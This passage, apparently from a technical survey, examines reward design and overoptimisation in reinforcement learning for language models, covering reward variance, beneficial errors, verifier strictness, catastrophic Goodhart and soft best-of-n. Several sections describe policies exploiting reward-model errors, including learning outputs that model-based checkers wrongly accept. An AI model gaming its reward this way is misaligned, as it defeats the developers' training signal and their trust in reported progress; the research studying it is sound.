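Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto stated the general version in 2009 as the optimal reward problem. They separate the designer's measure of success, F, from the reward r that the agent receives. The designer picks the r that maximises

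average of F(h), where h is the history that the agent produces when its reward is r

An agent that learns and plans perfectly does best when its reward r equals the true reward F, but an agent with limited abilities may do better with a different reward. Suppose a robot plans two steps ahead and the only true reward is at an exit five steps away. Under the true reward, every plan it considers is worth 0, so it has no reason to move towards the exit. A small extra reward for each step closer solves this problem.

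If the true reward r* is among the candidates, the best candidate does at least as well as r*. But the designer has to measure F to find the best candidate, and if the measurements are noisy, a search over many candidates is subject to the optimizer's curse.

### Why a correct ranking can train slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how this applies to policy-gradient training. Its central quantity is reward variance, the variance of the learned reward across the outputs the policy currently produces for a prompt.

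The effect is easiest to see in a policy that has a separate adjustable score, or logit, for each output. Without a KL penalty, policy gradient changes the logit of output y at the rate

q(y) · (r(y) − V)

where q(y) is the output's current probability and V is the policy's current average reward. If all the likely outputs have almost the same reward, r(y) − V is close to zero for each of them and the policy hardly moves. This is true even if the reward ranks every output correctly.

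For language models, Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least a constant times v^(−1/3), where v is the initial reward variance averaged over the training prompts. Cutting v by a factor of 1,000 makes this lower bound ten times as large. The bound applies to both the true reward and the learned one. They prove it by showing that the higher derivatives are small as well as the gradient, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training begins.

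They also construct an extreme case with two reward models. The first ranks every output correctly but gives them such similar scores that training can take arbitrarily long. The second gives one good output a high score and ranks nearly all the other pairs incorrectly. Training with the second model raises the true reward much faster, because policy gradient needs only one good output that scores well above the rest. Best-of-n depends only on the ranking, so it would do better with the first model.

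The best reward model also depends on the policy. A reward that separates two outputs and scores all others the same gives a policy that rarely produces those two almost nothing to learn from, but it can work well for a policy that produces them often.

Scaling up every reward raises the variance, but it is not a reliable fix. When the variance is low, sampling noise can dominate the estimated gradient, and scaling multiplies the noise along with the gradient. In preliminary tests, scaling did not change the trends that Razin and colleagues found.

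### Early gains from less accurate rewards

In the main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares the rewards of several outputs for the same prompt. A gold reward model stood in for the true reward. They trained five other reward models on different mixtures of data, ranging from comparisons of the policy's own outputs to comparisons of outputs from other models. They also built a sixth reward that ranked everything correctly but had low variance, and for comparison they trained the language model directly on the gold reward.

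| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, all pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66% |
| Learned, half from the policy | 0.555 | 64% |
| Learned, none from the policy | 0.314 | 59% |
| Correct ranking, low variance | 0.111 | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |

Training on the low-variance reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate rewards did. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward did better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned rewards, and in some cases fell as the policy exploited their errors.

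Razin and colleagues made the low-variance reward by multiplying the true reward by 0.001 on half of the prompts, so the policy received almost no guidance there. An optimiser that standardises rewards separately for each prompt, such as the policy-gradient method GRPO, would mostly undo this scaling.

Scale may also explain part of the learned reward's lead over the true reward. Razin and colleagues gave every reward the same overall variance, 1, across prompts and outputs. The true reward's variance within prompts was 0.256, so about three quarters of its variation was between prompts, where it can't help the policy choose between answers. Within a prompt, the scores of the best-separated learned reward were spread about 1.6 times as widely, which has much the same effect as a smaller β. But changing β or the learning rate did not noticeably alter the trends. The pattern also held under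 a different normalisation that equalised the average variance within prompts, although the correlation between the original variance and the gain in true reward fell from 0.41 to 0.28 in the smaller model used for this test.

A short calculation helps to explain both the early lead and its cost. When β is large, an exact KL-regularised optimiser that uses a learned reward raises the average true reward by about

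c · s · s* / β

where c is the correlation between the learned and true rewards on the reference model's outputs, and s and s* are their standard deviations. The divergence is about s²/(2β²). Suppose s* = 1 and β = 10. A learned reward with c = 0.6 and s = 2 gains 0.12, while the true reward gains only 0.10. But the learned reward uses four times as much divergence. If the developer doubles β to equalise the divergence, its gain falls to 0.06.

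For a given small divergence, then, only the correlation matters, and no reward does better than r*. Consistent with this, Razin and colleagues found in their experiments that training with accurate reward models usually reached a given level of true reward with less divergence from the initial policy. A wider spread of rewards helps when training time is limited, but not when the limit is on divergence.

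Noise can also make a reward model seem more useful for training than it is, because an independent error in the learned reward increases its variance without increasing its covariance with the true reward. Razin and colleagues tested four public reward models on several language models. One of them, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every initial policy but was the least accurate on the policies' own outputs. Training one version of Llama 3.2 1B on RM-Gemma-2B raised that reward model's own score by 0.34, the largest such increase among the four, but raised the true reward by only 0.10.

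In the main experiment, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch, and an average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. These figures come from only six rewards. In three further versions with a smaller language model, the correlation for variance alone was between 0.26 and 0.41.

### Errors that do nothing and errors that help

Reward variance at the start of training can also be misleading. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues classify reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial by analysing which outputs gain probability during training.

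They analyse a linear softmax policy for a single prompt. Each output y has a fixed feature vector φ(y), and its probability is proportional to exp(φ(y) · θ), where θ is the vector of parameters being trained. Training follows the exact gradient in very small steps, without a KL penalty. The logit of y then changes at the rate

q(y) · (r(y) − V) · ‖φ(y)‖² + sum over other outputs z of q(z) · (r(z) − V) · φ(z) · φ(y)

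The first term is the output's own effect on its logit. The second carries over the effects of outputs with similar features.

An error is usually benign if the affected output's learned reward is below the policy's initial average reward. This average never falls during training, so the output always pushes its own logit down, and scoring it −1 or −0.5 makes little difference. The exceptions are when the output is the best one, or when its features are so similar to those of highly rewarded outputs that they can pull its logit up.

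An error is also benign if the initial policy almost never produces the affected output, because q(y) multiplies the output's contribution. A limited optimiser may therefore never exploit a rare error that an exact one would, as in the earlier example where an exact optimiser raised a harmful output's probability from one in a million to 55%. The difference is training time. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on a set of outputs can shift the final policy by at most a chosen tolerance if the set's initial probability is small enough, but the required probability shrinks exponentially with training time. If the feature vectors have length 1, the reward errors are at most 2 and the tolerance is 0.01, the set's initial probability must be below about 1 in 2 million for one unit of training time, and below 1 in 48 billion for two.

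The beneficial errors are in the scores given to mediocre outputs. Shang and colleagues illustrate them with a policy that starts with a 5% chance of the best output and a 50% chance of a mediocre one, while three bad outputs share the remaining 45%. The feature vectors are orthonormal, so the second term in the formula is zero. The table shows how fast each logit changes at the start, first under the true reward and then under a learned reward that scores the mediocre output −1.

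| Output | Initial probability | True reward | Rate under true reward | Rate with the mediocre output underrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Each bad output | 0.15 | −1 | −0.15 | −0.015 |

Under the true reward, the mediocre output's logit rises eight times as fast as the best output's, because the policy produces it ten times as often. The best output's probability actually falls at first. The policy soon produces little except the mediocre output, and then almost stops improving. When only these two outputs are left and the best has probability p, p grows at the rate

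2g · p² · (1 − p)²

where g is the gap between their rewards. With the true gap of 0.2 and p = 0.03, this is about 0.0003 per unit of time. Underrating the mediocre output makes the gap 2 and the growth ten times as fast. It also prevents the stall, since the best output is now the only one whose logit rises at the start.

In this example, the initial reward variance is 0.82 under the true reward and 0.19 under the altered one, so choosing the reward with the higher initial variance would select the true reward. That would be the wrong choice, because training under the true reward stalls when the variance collapses later, once the policy mostly produces the mediocre output.

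The theorem generalises the example. As the best output's initial probability, p₀, shrinks, the time to get close to the maximum true reward grows at least as fast as p₀^(−14/13) under the true reward, and at most as fast as 1/p₀ when the learned reward underrates the mediocre output. The ratio between the two times can therefore be made arbitrarily large by making p₀ small enough, but the proven ratio grows very slowly. To raise it tenfold, p₀ would have to shrink by a factor of 10^13. The proof also requires the policy's initial probability of producing the mediocre output to be about 90% or more, although the stall appears in simulations where it is 50%.

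An error can help without changing the ranking. In the example, a score of −0.9 for the mediocre output would still place it above the bad ones, and its logit would still fall because the policy's initial average score would be −0.85. So the result counts against matching the true reward gaps but is compatible with order consistency. By the same mechanism, training can stall on a common bad output if noisy labels raise it to a mediocre score, even though the best output still ranks first.

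Giving a mediocre output a low score can lose its benefit when that output and the best one have similar features. Learning to produce one then also helps the policy learn the other, so the low score may keep the policy from learning the best output. If their features point in opposing directions, the policy stalls for longer, possibly permanently.

### Whether to give partial credit

Shang and colleagues tested this idea on language models by giving each prompt two formatting constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. An output was correct only if it satisfied both. One reward gave 0.5 for each satisfied constraint, and the other gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise.

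When a 1.7-billion-parameter model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, training with partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while training with the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. When the two constraints were about equally easy at the start, both rewards tended to work.

The stricter, all-or-nothing reward was also riskier. In the setting where it did better, the model learned both constraints in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest. The model has to produce a fully correct output by chance before this reward can reinforce anything. With other pairs of constraints, the model learned both from partial credit, and the all-or-nothing reward failed. Shang and colleagues cite other work in which correct outputs were almost absent at first, and starting with partial credit before switching to the all-or-nothing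 reward did better than using the latter throughout.

### Predicting which reward model will train well

If some errors do no harm, counting every misranked pair equally is a poor way to evaluate a reward model. Shang and colleagues propose harm-aware accuracy, which does not penalise a wrong ranking if all the rejected outputs score below the policy's average learned reward for that prompt, because such outputs are unlikely to gain probability. The developer estimates this average from a few samples (ten in the paper's experiments). Another version of the metric gives more weight to comparisons of outputs that the policy is likely to produce.

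They trained each of four language models (1 to 3 billion parameters) with 13 reward models, and compared each measure with the gain in a gold reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy and led to better choices of reward model. Weighting by probability did not help consistently. Even so, the rank correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative.

Shang and colleagues suggest that rankings may contain too little information about the true reward for any such measure to work well. Their theory leaves out neural networks, sampled gradients and interactions between prompts. It also covers only rewards for complete outputs, so the results could differ for conversations with several turns. The evidence that some errors speed up training is therefore much stronger than the evidence that a developer can identify them in advance.

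### Transforming the reward on purpose

Instead of relying on helpful errors, a developer can reshape a reward deliberately. Wang and colleagues, whose example of two nearly perfect responses appeared earlier, replace the Bradley-Terry reward r(y) with

log σ(r(y) − r₀)

where σ is again the logistic function and r₀ is the reward of a reference answer to the same prompt, so σ(r(y) − r₀) is the Bradley-Terry probability that y beats it. Optimising the logarithm of this probability with β = 1 gives a policy proportional to p(y) · σ(r(y) − r₀), which is the reference model conditioned on producing a better answer than the reference one.

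The transformation treats an answer as good or not good, so improving a weak answer raises the transformed reward more than improving a strong one by the same amount. Raising an answer's score from 2 below the reference to 1 below adds 0.81 to the transformed reward, while raising it from 2 above to 3 above adds only 0.08. Training therefore concentrates on prompts where the policy still does badly, and the policy gains less from very high scores that may be errors.

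The transformation also changes how several rewards combine. Suppose one answer scores 0 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, relative to the reference, while another scores 5 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness. The second answer has the higher raw total, 1 compared with 0. After the transformation, the first answer ranks higher, with a total of −1.39 compared with −4.02. If the two qualities are independent, the sum of the transformed rewards is the log-probability that an answer is good in both respects. Wang and colleagues report substantial improvements over untransformed rewards when training language models to be both helpful and harmless.

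*InfAlign* reshapes the reward for a model whose outputs will later go through best-of-n selection. It measures success by how often the best of n outputs from the trained model beats the best of n from the reference model. The method first replaces each reward with its quantile u, as described earlier, and then applies a function suited to the decoding procedure. KL-regularised training on the transformed reward produces the best policy for this measure.

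The form of the function is easy to derive for a policy that stays close to the reference model. The best of n reference outputs has a quantile below u with probability u^n. Working out how a small increase in the policy's probability at quantile u changes the win rate gives a reward proportional to

u^(2n − 1)

up to an added constant. For n = 1, this is the quantile itself. For n = 4, it is u^7, so moving from the 90th percentile to the top is worth about 26 times as much as moving from the 50th to the 60th. Ordinary drafts hardly matter because best-of-n will discard them, so the policy should take more risks to produce an excellent one. *InfAlign* uses an exponential function of the quantile, which also rises steeply near the top, and reports best-of-n win rates several per cent higher than those of standard methods. When an attacker keeps the worst of n outputs, the function has to be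 steep at the bottom instead.

The log-sigmoid transformation compresses the gaps between high scores, while *InfAlign* and the analysis of mediocre outputs support widening them. For answers that score 2 and 4 above the reference, the log-sigmoid reduces the gap from 2 to 0.11. By the growth formula above, a policy choosing between just these two would then move towards the higher-scoring answer about 18 times more slowly. This slowdown is harmful if that answer really is better, but useful if the difference in scores comes from label noise. The developer therefore needs to know how accurate the learned reward is at the top of its range, as well as which optimiser will use it.

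Both transformations also change the measure of success from average true reward to the chance of a good answer or of winning a best-of-n contest, so they don't contradict the theorem about r*.

### False positives and false negatives

For a binary reward, such as whether an answer passes a check, the remaining design choice is how strict to make the check. A stricter check rewards fewer failed attempts (false positives) but withholds the reward from more successful ones (false negatives).

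Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, compared false positive and false negative rewards in a task where a robot arm had to reach a target position. In some runs they randomly turned rewards for failure into rewards for success (false positives), and in others they did the reverse (false negatives). The agent still learned when the rate of false negatives was very high, but its performance dropped sharply as false positives became more common.

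They reason that a false positive encourages the agent to return to a state that does not achieve the task, while after a false negative the agent can still learn from other successful states that earn the reward. They therefore used the strictest possible rule, giving a positive reward only when the robot's observation exactly matched the goal observation. Exact matches almost never happen with camera images, so they relabelled some past attempts as if the observation the robot reached had been its goal. With this relabelling, the robot performed about as well as one trained with access to the true state.

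The asymmetry is not built into random errors, however. If a check wrongly accepts a failure with probability f and wrongly rejects a success with probability m, the average recorded reward is 1 − m for a success and f for a failure. As with uniform flips, this shrinks the expected policy gradient, here to 1 − m − f times its size, without changing its direction. The difference comes from sampling noise. If the gradients of the log-probability are about equally long for all outputs, the number of samples needed for a given precision is roughly proportional to

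a · (1 − a) / (1 − m − f)²

where a is the share of outputs that the check accepts. Suppose a lenient check accepts every success and 10% of failures, while a strict one rejects half of the successes and accepts 1% of failures. If the policy succeeds 2% of the time, the lenient check needs about 1.6 times as many samples as the strict one, because most of the outputs it accepts are failures. If the policy succeeds 80% of the time, the strict check needs about 5.5 times as many as the lenient one. Lin and colleagues' preference for strictness thus suits the start of a hard task better than the end.

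Work on language models fits this pattern. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studied automatic checks of mathematical answers. Rule-based checks often rejected correct answers written in an unexpected format, and these false negatives did more damage as the policy became stronger. Checks that used a language model were more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but during training the policy learned to produce patterns that these checks wrongly accepted.

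These learned exploits are a better reason for strictness than random errors are. The policy can learn to exploit a check that always accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, and more samples only help it find such answers. If the check instead always rejects one style of correct answer, it pushes the policy towards other correct styles, if any exist. The experiments by Shang and colleagues show that strictness has a limit, since a reward that is too strict for the initial policy may never reward anything.

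## The view that the optimiser, not the reward, should be changed

Every adjustment described so far requires the developer to know something about the errors in the learned reward, such as the flip rate, the spread of true rewards or which scores are uncertain. A strong optimiser moves towards unusual outputs, where nobody has checked that this knowledge still holds. Some researchers therefore leave the learned reward alone and limit how hard they optimise it. They may draw fewer candidates, choose among them less greedily, or penalise departures from the reference model more heavily.

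### Qualities that the reward leaves out

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives a philosophical argument for restraint. It concerns rewards that omit something valuable, so it would apply even if the labels had no random errors.

Neth starts from a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in which the world has several valuable features and limited resources to divide among them. True utility depends on all the features, but the proxy depends on only some of them and rises with each of those. Maximising the proxy then pushes every omitted feature to its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were higher, we could lower it and use the freed resources to raise a feature that the proxy includes.

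In Neth's example, happiness x and beauty y must satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. True utility is x + y, while the proxy is x alone. If both start at 3, raising x increases true utility at first, from 6 to about 6.6. Further gains in x then require cuts in y, and the process ends at x = 4.25 and y = 0, where true utility is only 4.25. If both start at 2, however, the same endpoint is a slight improvement.

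Omitting a feature doesn't always make optimisation harmful, but Neth proposes a condition, called Actual Balance, under which it does. Some omitted feature must currently be above its minimum, and every feasible state that minimises it must be worse than the current one. Maximising the proxy then eventually leads to a worse outcome than doing nothing. Neth prefers this to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition, which excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. But much of the argument still depends on a judgement about values, because someone has to show that an omitted feature is indispensable. The result also concerns the long run and doesn't include an estimate of how soon the harm begins.

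The argument depends only on which state maximises the proxy, so changing the reward without changing how it ranks states doesn't avoid the problem. More labels don't help if annotators all overlook the same feature. Neth suggests "chill optimization", which means optimising the proxy until true utility starts to fall, then stopping to build a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether true utility is rising or falling, but Neth acknowledges that even this is hard to know, because the harm may be delayed and other events may affect utility.

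### Catastrophic Goodhart

Random errors in the learned reward can also make an optimiser fail, even one with a KL penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the learned reward as the true reward plus an error, and shows that the outcome depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of it exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

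Kwa and colleagues prove that when the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, policies can achieve arbitrarily high average learned reward while diverging arbitrarily little from that model.

To build such a policy, choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of scoring above it to c/t, where c is the desired gain. Outputs on the same side of the threshold keep their relative probabilities. The average learned reward rises by about c or more, and the divergence is at most about

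(c/t) · log(c / (t · T))

where T is the reference model's probability of exceeding t. With heavy tails, log(1/T) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as the threshold rises.

For example, suppose the learned reward of the reference model's outputs follows a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a variance of 3. About one output in a billion then scores above 1,000. A policy that scores above 1,000 on 1% of its outputs gains about 15 in average learned reward, with a divergence of 0.15. A policy that scores above a million on one output in 100,000 gains the same 15 with a divergence of only 0.0003. If the learned reward were Gaussian with the same variance, a gain of 15 would require a divergence of at least 37.5.

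The true reward barely increases. If it follows a standard normal distribution under the reference model, a divergence of 0.0003 can change its average by at most about 0.02, so nearly all of the gain of 15 is error.

Raising β does not solve the problem. The formula for the best KL-regularised policy divides by the reference model's average of exp(reward/β). With heavy tails, this average is infinite for every β, so the objective has no maximum.

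Light-tailed errors can be much less harmful. According to Kwa and colleagues, if the true reward and the error are both light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the average true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. For example, if both are Gaussian with variance 1, optimising their sum raises the average true reward by 1/β.

This result requires the error to be independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is standard normal, and the score has an error with variance 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and no error otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from that middle range, so selecting for higher scores never raises the average true reward much above 1. They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why optimisation harms true reward in experiments where the learned reward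 looks light-tailed.

They also point out that the theorem shows that bad policies with low divergence exist, but not that training finds them. They think training with a fixed β is more likely to keep increasing both the reward and the divergence, which may still raise the true reward. They are more worried about training that caps the divergence or keeps adjusting β to hold it near a target. Under such training, a policy that already exploits extreme errors can shift to exploiting even larger ones, while its ordinary outputs get worse to keep the divergence within the limit.

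### Whether reshaping avoids the theorem

The theorem is about optimising the raw score, so it doesn't rule out success with a reshaped one. With normal true rewards and Cauchy errors, the posterior mean of the true reward never exceeds about 0.75, so no policy could raise it by 15. If the prior and noise model are correct, any policy that raises the posterior mean also raises the expected true reward.

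Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, and note that researchers training agents on Atari games clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. But they warn against clipping when the true reward is heavy-tailed. A trading agent with clipped profits would get the same reward for a huge gain as for one at the clipping limit, and likewise for losses.

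It is hard to find out which case applies. As the section on shrinkage explained, a score of 10 is almost all error if the errors are Cauchy and the true rewards are normal, but almost all true reward if we swap the two distributions. Both cases produce exactly the same distribution of scores, so we could not distinguish them even with unlimited scores from the reference model. We would need careful labels on extreme outputs to do that.

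Kwa and colleagues could not observe errors directly, so they examined the rewards that two open reward models gave to sampled text. The rewards for text from a chat model looked approximately normal. The distribution for random tokens was less clear, and one plot for the larger reward model contained an outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. They also searched for token sequences with very high rewards. Producing the highest-reward sequence they found 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats of divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. This is evidence against an exploit in that model that raises reward substantially with little divergence, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences.

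Whether reshaping helps also depends on the optimiser. Kwa and colleagues prove a version of their result for a policy that keeps any output scoring above a threshold. If the errors are heavy-tailed enough compared with the true reward, the average true reward of the kept outputs returns to the reference model's average as the threshold rises. In the Cauchy example, outputs that score above 10 have an average true reward of only about 0.1. Applying a strictly increasing transformation to both the score and the threshold wouldn't change which outputs are kept. The posterior mean helps because it falls again at extreme scores, which reverses part of the ranking.

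### Softening the choice among drafts

Soft best-of-n is a less greedy version of best-of-n. It draws n outputs and selects one of them with probability proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the output's learned reward. A very small β gives ordinary best-of-n, while a very large one gives a random choice among the n outputs. For a fixed β, the policy approaches the KL-regularised optimum as n grows.

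*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses this extra setting to hedge against errors in the learned reward. Its algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a sample of outputs with both learned and true rewards, replaces each learned reward with its quantile u under the reference model, and finds the n or β that gives the highest average true reward. For soft best-of-n, the best β is where u and the true reward are uncorrelated among the selected outputs, because selecting more strongly would then raise the average u without raising the average true reward.

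Suppose the average true reward at quantile u is u − 0.5 · u^20. It rises until about the 89th percentile and then falls, because the highest scores are mostly errors. Best-of-n achieves

n/(n + 1) − 0.5 · n/(n + 20)

which peaks at 0.75 when n = 8 and drops to 0.51 when n = 1,000. HedgeTune would choose n = 8.

HedgeTune needs true rewards for its sample, which weakens this as an argument against adjusting rewards. A developer with enough of that data could estimate the whole curve and use u − 0.5 · u^20 as the reward. Best-of-n would then approach 0.84 as n grows, which is better than any choice of n achieves with the original score. Hedging makes more sense when the developer has enough true rewards to choose one setting but too few to estimate the curve, especially at its top end.

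Khalaf and colleagues state that as n rises, the average true reward only rises, only falls, or changes direction once. They claim this for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but it fails for some of them. Suppose the true reward is 1 between the 40th and 80th percentiles of the score and in the top 0.1%, and 0 elsewhere. The average true reward under best-of-n is then 0.40 at n = 1, 0.48 at n = 2, 0.03 at n = 20 and 0.63 at n = 1,000, so it changes direction twice. The claim holds if the true reward itself changes direction at most once as the score rises. A developer who can't assume this has to check a wide range of values of n.

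In one test, they used 60,000 responses to a single prompt and altered the rewards so that the learned and true rewards disagreed only on the top 5%. With about 50 or more responses to choose from, soft best-of-n with a tuned β averaged about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. They also trained small reward models on comparisons with 25% label noise. When best-of-n overoptimised, tuning β recovered its peak true reward. When optimising the learned reward always lowered the true reward, the best setting of β was the one that ignored the learned reward.

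One proposed version of best-of-n draws the number of drafts from a Poisson distribution and adds one. When scores are quantiles, its divergence from the original model exceeds that of the KL-regularised policy with the same average score by at most 0.007 nats. A developer can therefore try many values of β without retraining the model.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* proves bounds on how much true reward soft best-of-n loses compared with always producing a best output. It too converts both rewards to quantiles. With unlimited drafts, the loss is at most

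E(β) · (√C + √C*) + β · log C*

Here 1/C* is the reference model's probability of producing an output with the highest true reward, and 1/C is its probability of producing one with the highest learned reward. E(β) measures the error in the learned reward. It is close to the root-mean-square error when β is large, and it approaches the largest error on any output as β approaches zero. Softening therefore reduces the influence of rare, large errors, but it increases the second term.

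For some errors, an intermediate β gives a smaller upper bound on the loss than ordinary best-of-n, but a smaller bound does not guarantee a smaller loss. The bounds can also be too loose to be useful. If C and C* are both 100, the bound is 20 · E(β) + 4.6β. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so this bound is uninformative once E(β) exceeds 0.05. For language models, C* can be far larger than 100 because the best single output may be extremely rare.

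The paper also reports an experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model, in which another language model's judgements served as the true reward. With a weak reward model, best-of-n selected less harmless drafts as the number of drafts grew, and soft selection reduced this loss of harmlessness.

### A stronger penalty on rare outputs

Khalaf and colleagues cite a proof by Audrey Huang and colleagues (2025) that best-of-n overoptimises when n is large. Huang and colleagues regularise the selection of drafts with the chi-squared divergence, which is the sum of q(y)²/p(y) over all outputs y, minus 1, where p is the original policy and q is the new one. For small changes to the policy, half the chi-squared divergence is about equal to the KL divergence, but the chi-squared divergence grows much faster when the new policy makes a rare output common.

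We can see the effect by maximising the average reward minus β/2 times the chi-squared divergence. The best policy is

q(y) = p(y) · (r(y) − k) / β

for outputs with a reward above k, and zero for the rest, where k is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. An output's probability now grows linearly with its reward instead of exponentially. In the earlier example of a harmful output with a mistaken score of 14, a KL-regularised optimiser with β = 1 raised its probability from one in a million to 55%. With the chi-squared penalty and the same β, its probability is 0.0015%.

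This penalty also prevents some cases of catastrophic Goodhart. The average of any quantity can change by at most the square root of the product of its variance and the chi-squared divergence. In the example with Student's t-distribution, a gain of 15 would therefore require a chi-squared divergence of at least 75. This bound requires a finite variance, so catastrophic Goodhart can still occur when the errors follow a Cauchy distribution.

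Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a similar penalty from an assumption about the errors. They suppose that the learned and true rewards have a known correlation ρ on the reference policy's behaviour. They then look for the policy that does best under the worst true reward with that correlation. If the policy raises the average learned reward by A standard deviations, the true reward rises, in its own standard deviations, by at least

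ρ · A − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − A²)

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. We can split the true reward into a part proportional to the learned reward and a part uncorrelated with it. The first part contributes ρ · A. The second is unknown, and in the worst case it falls wherever the policy has moved for reasons that the learned reward does not explain. An earlier method by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan also penalises the square root of χ², but without subtracting A².

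Suppose, for example, that true rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and that the learned reward is wrong about only one output, which it scores 14 too high. This output has an average true reward and a probability of one in a million, so the correlation ρ is about 0.9999. A policy that produces this output 55% of the time appears to gain 7.7, but the penalty is also 7.7, so the guaranteed gain is correctly zero. However, the developer must know ρ very accurately. A sample of 10,000 outputs has a 99% chance of missing the error, in which case the estimated correlation would be exactly 1 and the penalty would be zero.

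Liu and colleagues tested their method on five tasks, including simulated traffic control, glucose monitoring and language-model training. It achieved better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method and was competitive on the true reward. They chose ρ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best worst-case result, but each value defines a different worst case. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose ρ. The guarantee also assumes that the policy never does anything the reference policy would not do, and some of the trained policies violated this assumption.

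### How one error affects different optimisers

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses five outputs to show that the damage from an error depends on where the error is and how the optimiser searches.

| Output | Reference probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
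| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, while proxy B overrates the most common one. Wahi compares KL-regularised optimisation and best-of-n with a restricted family of policies that represents changes to a prompt. This family can only shift probability along one fixed direction, from a towards e or back, and only by a limited amount. The next table adds the chi-squared policy with k = 0, which multiplies each output's probability by its score and rescales the results so they add up to one.

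| Optimiser | Average true reward with proxy A | Average true reward with proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| KL-regularised, β = 1/6 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| KL-regularised, β = 1/20 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Best-of-8 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Best-of-4,096 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Restricted family at its limit | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Chi-squared with k = 0 | 0.65 | 0.27 |

With proxy A, moderate optimisation more than doubles the true reward, and only strong optimisation reaches the errors. The restricted family does fairly well because it can't concentrate entirely on output e. With proxy B, every optimiser does worse than the reference model, and even two drafts reduce the average to 0.18. The same restriction gives little protection here because even weak optimisation reaches the error. Wahi also shows in a separate example that a policy closer to the reference model can exploit an error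 more than a policy further away does.

The proxies' correlations with the true reward explain much of the difference. On the reference model's outputs, the correlation is 0.93 for proxy A and −0.43 for proxy B. A developer could detect the problem with proxy B by carefully checking a few dozen ordinary outputs. Proxy A's errors are harder to find because they affect only 4% of outputs. These calculations are exact, but the example is invented, so they show that this can happen but not how often it happens in language models.

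### When the two views coincide

Under KL-regularised optimisation, rescaling the reward is equivalent to changing β. For example, multiplying proxy A by 0.3 at β = 1/20 gives the same policy as raising β to 1/6. Either change brings the true reward from 0.40 back to 0.67. Soft best-of-n has the same property. Rescaling doesn't affect ordinary best-of-n, so the developer would have to reduce n instead. If training adjusts β automatically to reach a target divergence, rescaling the reward has no effect, because β changes to compensate.

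Some changes to the optimiser are equivalent to reshaping the reward as a function of its scores, not just rescaling it. Any policy q that gives probability only to outputs the reference model p can produce is the KL-regularised optimum for the reward β · log(q(y)/p(y)). Switching to the chi-squared penalty is therefore equivalent to keeping the KL penalty and replacing the reward with β · log(r(y) − k), up to a constant for each prompt. If no scores tie, best-of-n is approximately equivalent to using β · (n − 1) · log u as the reward.

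These methods still can't replace item-by-item adjustments. They treat two outputs with the same score alike, even if one score comes from a single careless rating and the other from a hundred careful ones. They also never favour the lower-scoring of two outputs relative to the reference model. In the section on shrinkage, an output with one rating of 10 had a lower posterior mean than an output with three ratings averaging 6. No choice of n or β would favour the second output, because neither setting uses the number of ratings.

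Proxy B needs a correction of this kind, because limiting the optimiser can at best preserve the reference model's average true reward of 0.31. If careful labels lowered the score of output a to 0, best-of-n would approach a true reward of 0.90, the highest available.

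## Whether label noise is the same for every item

Proxy B's error concerns one output. Whether real reward models contain errors like this depends largely on how label noise varies between items. If every comparison has the same flip rate or temperature, noise mostly compresses the reward, and a developer can compensate by fitting the right noise model or tuning β. In the earlier example, uniform flips reversed a ranking only because annotators had compared the answers with different alternatives. If noise depends on the item, the best-fitting reward can rank outputs wrongly even with unlimited labels spread equally across all pairs.

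### Attention as a multiplier

Xing's full model adds a default to the attention factor described earlier, and both can differ from pair to pair:

log-odds of the label = default + attention × true reward gap

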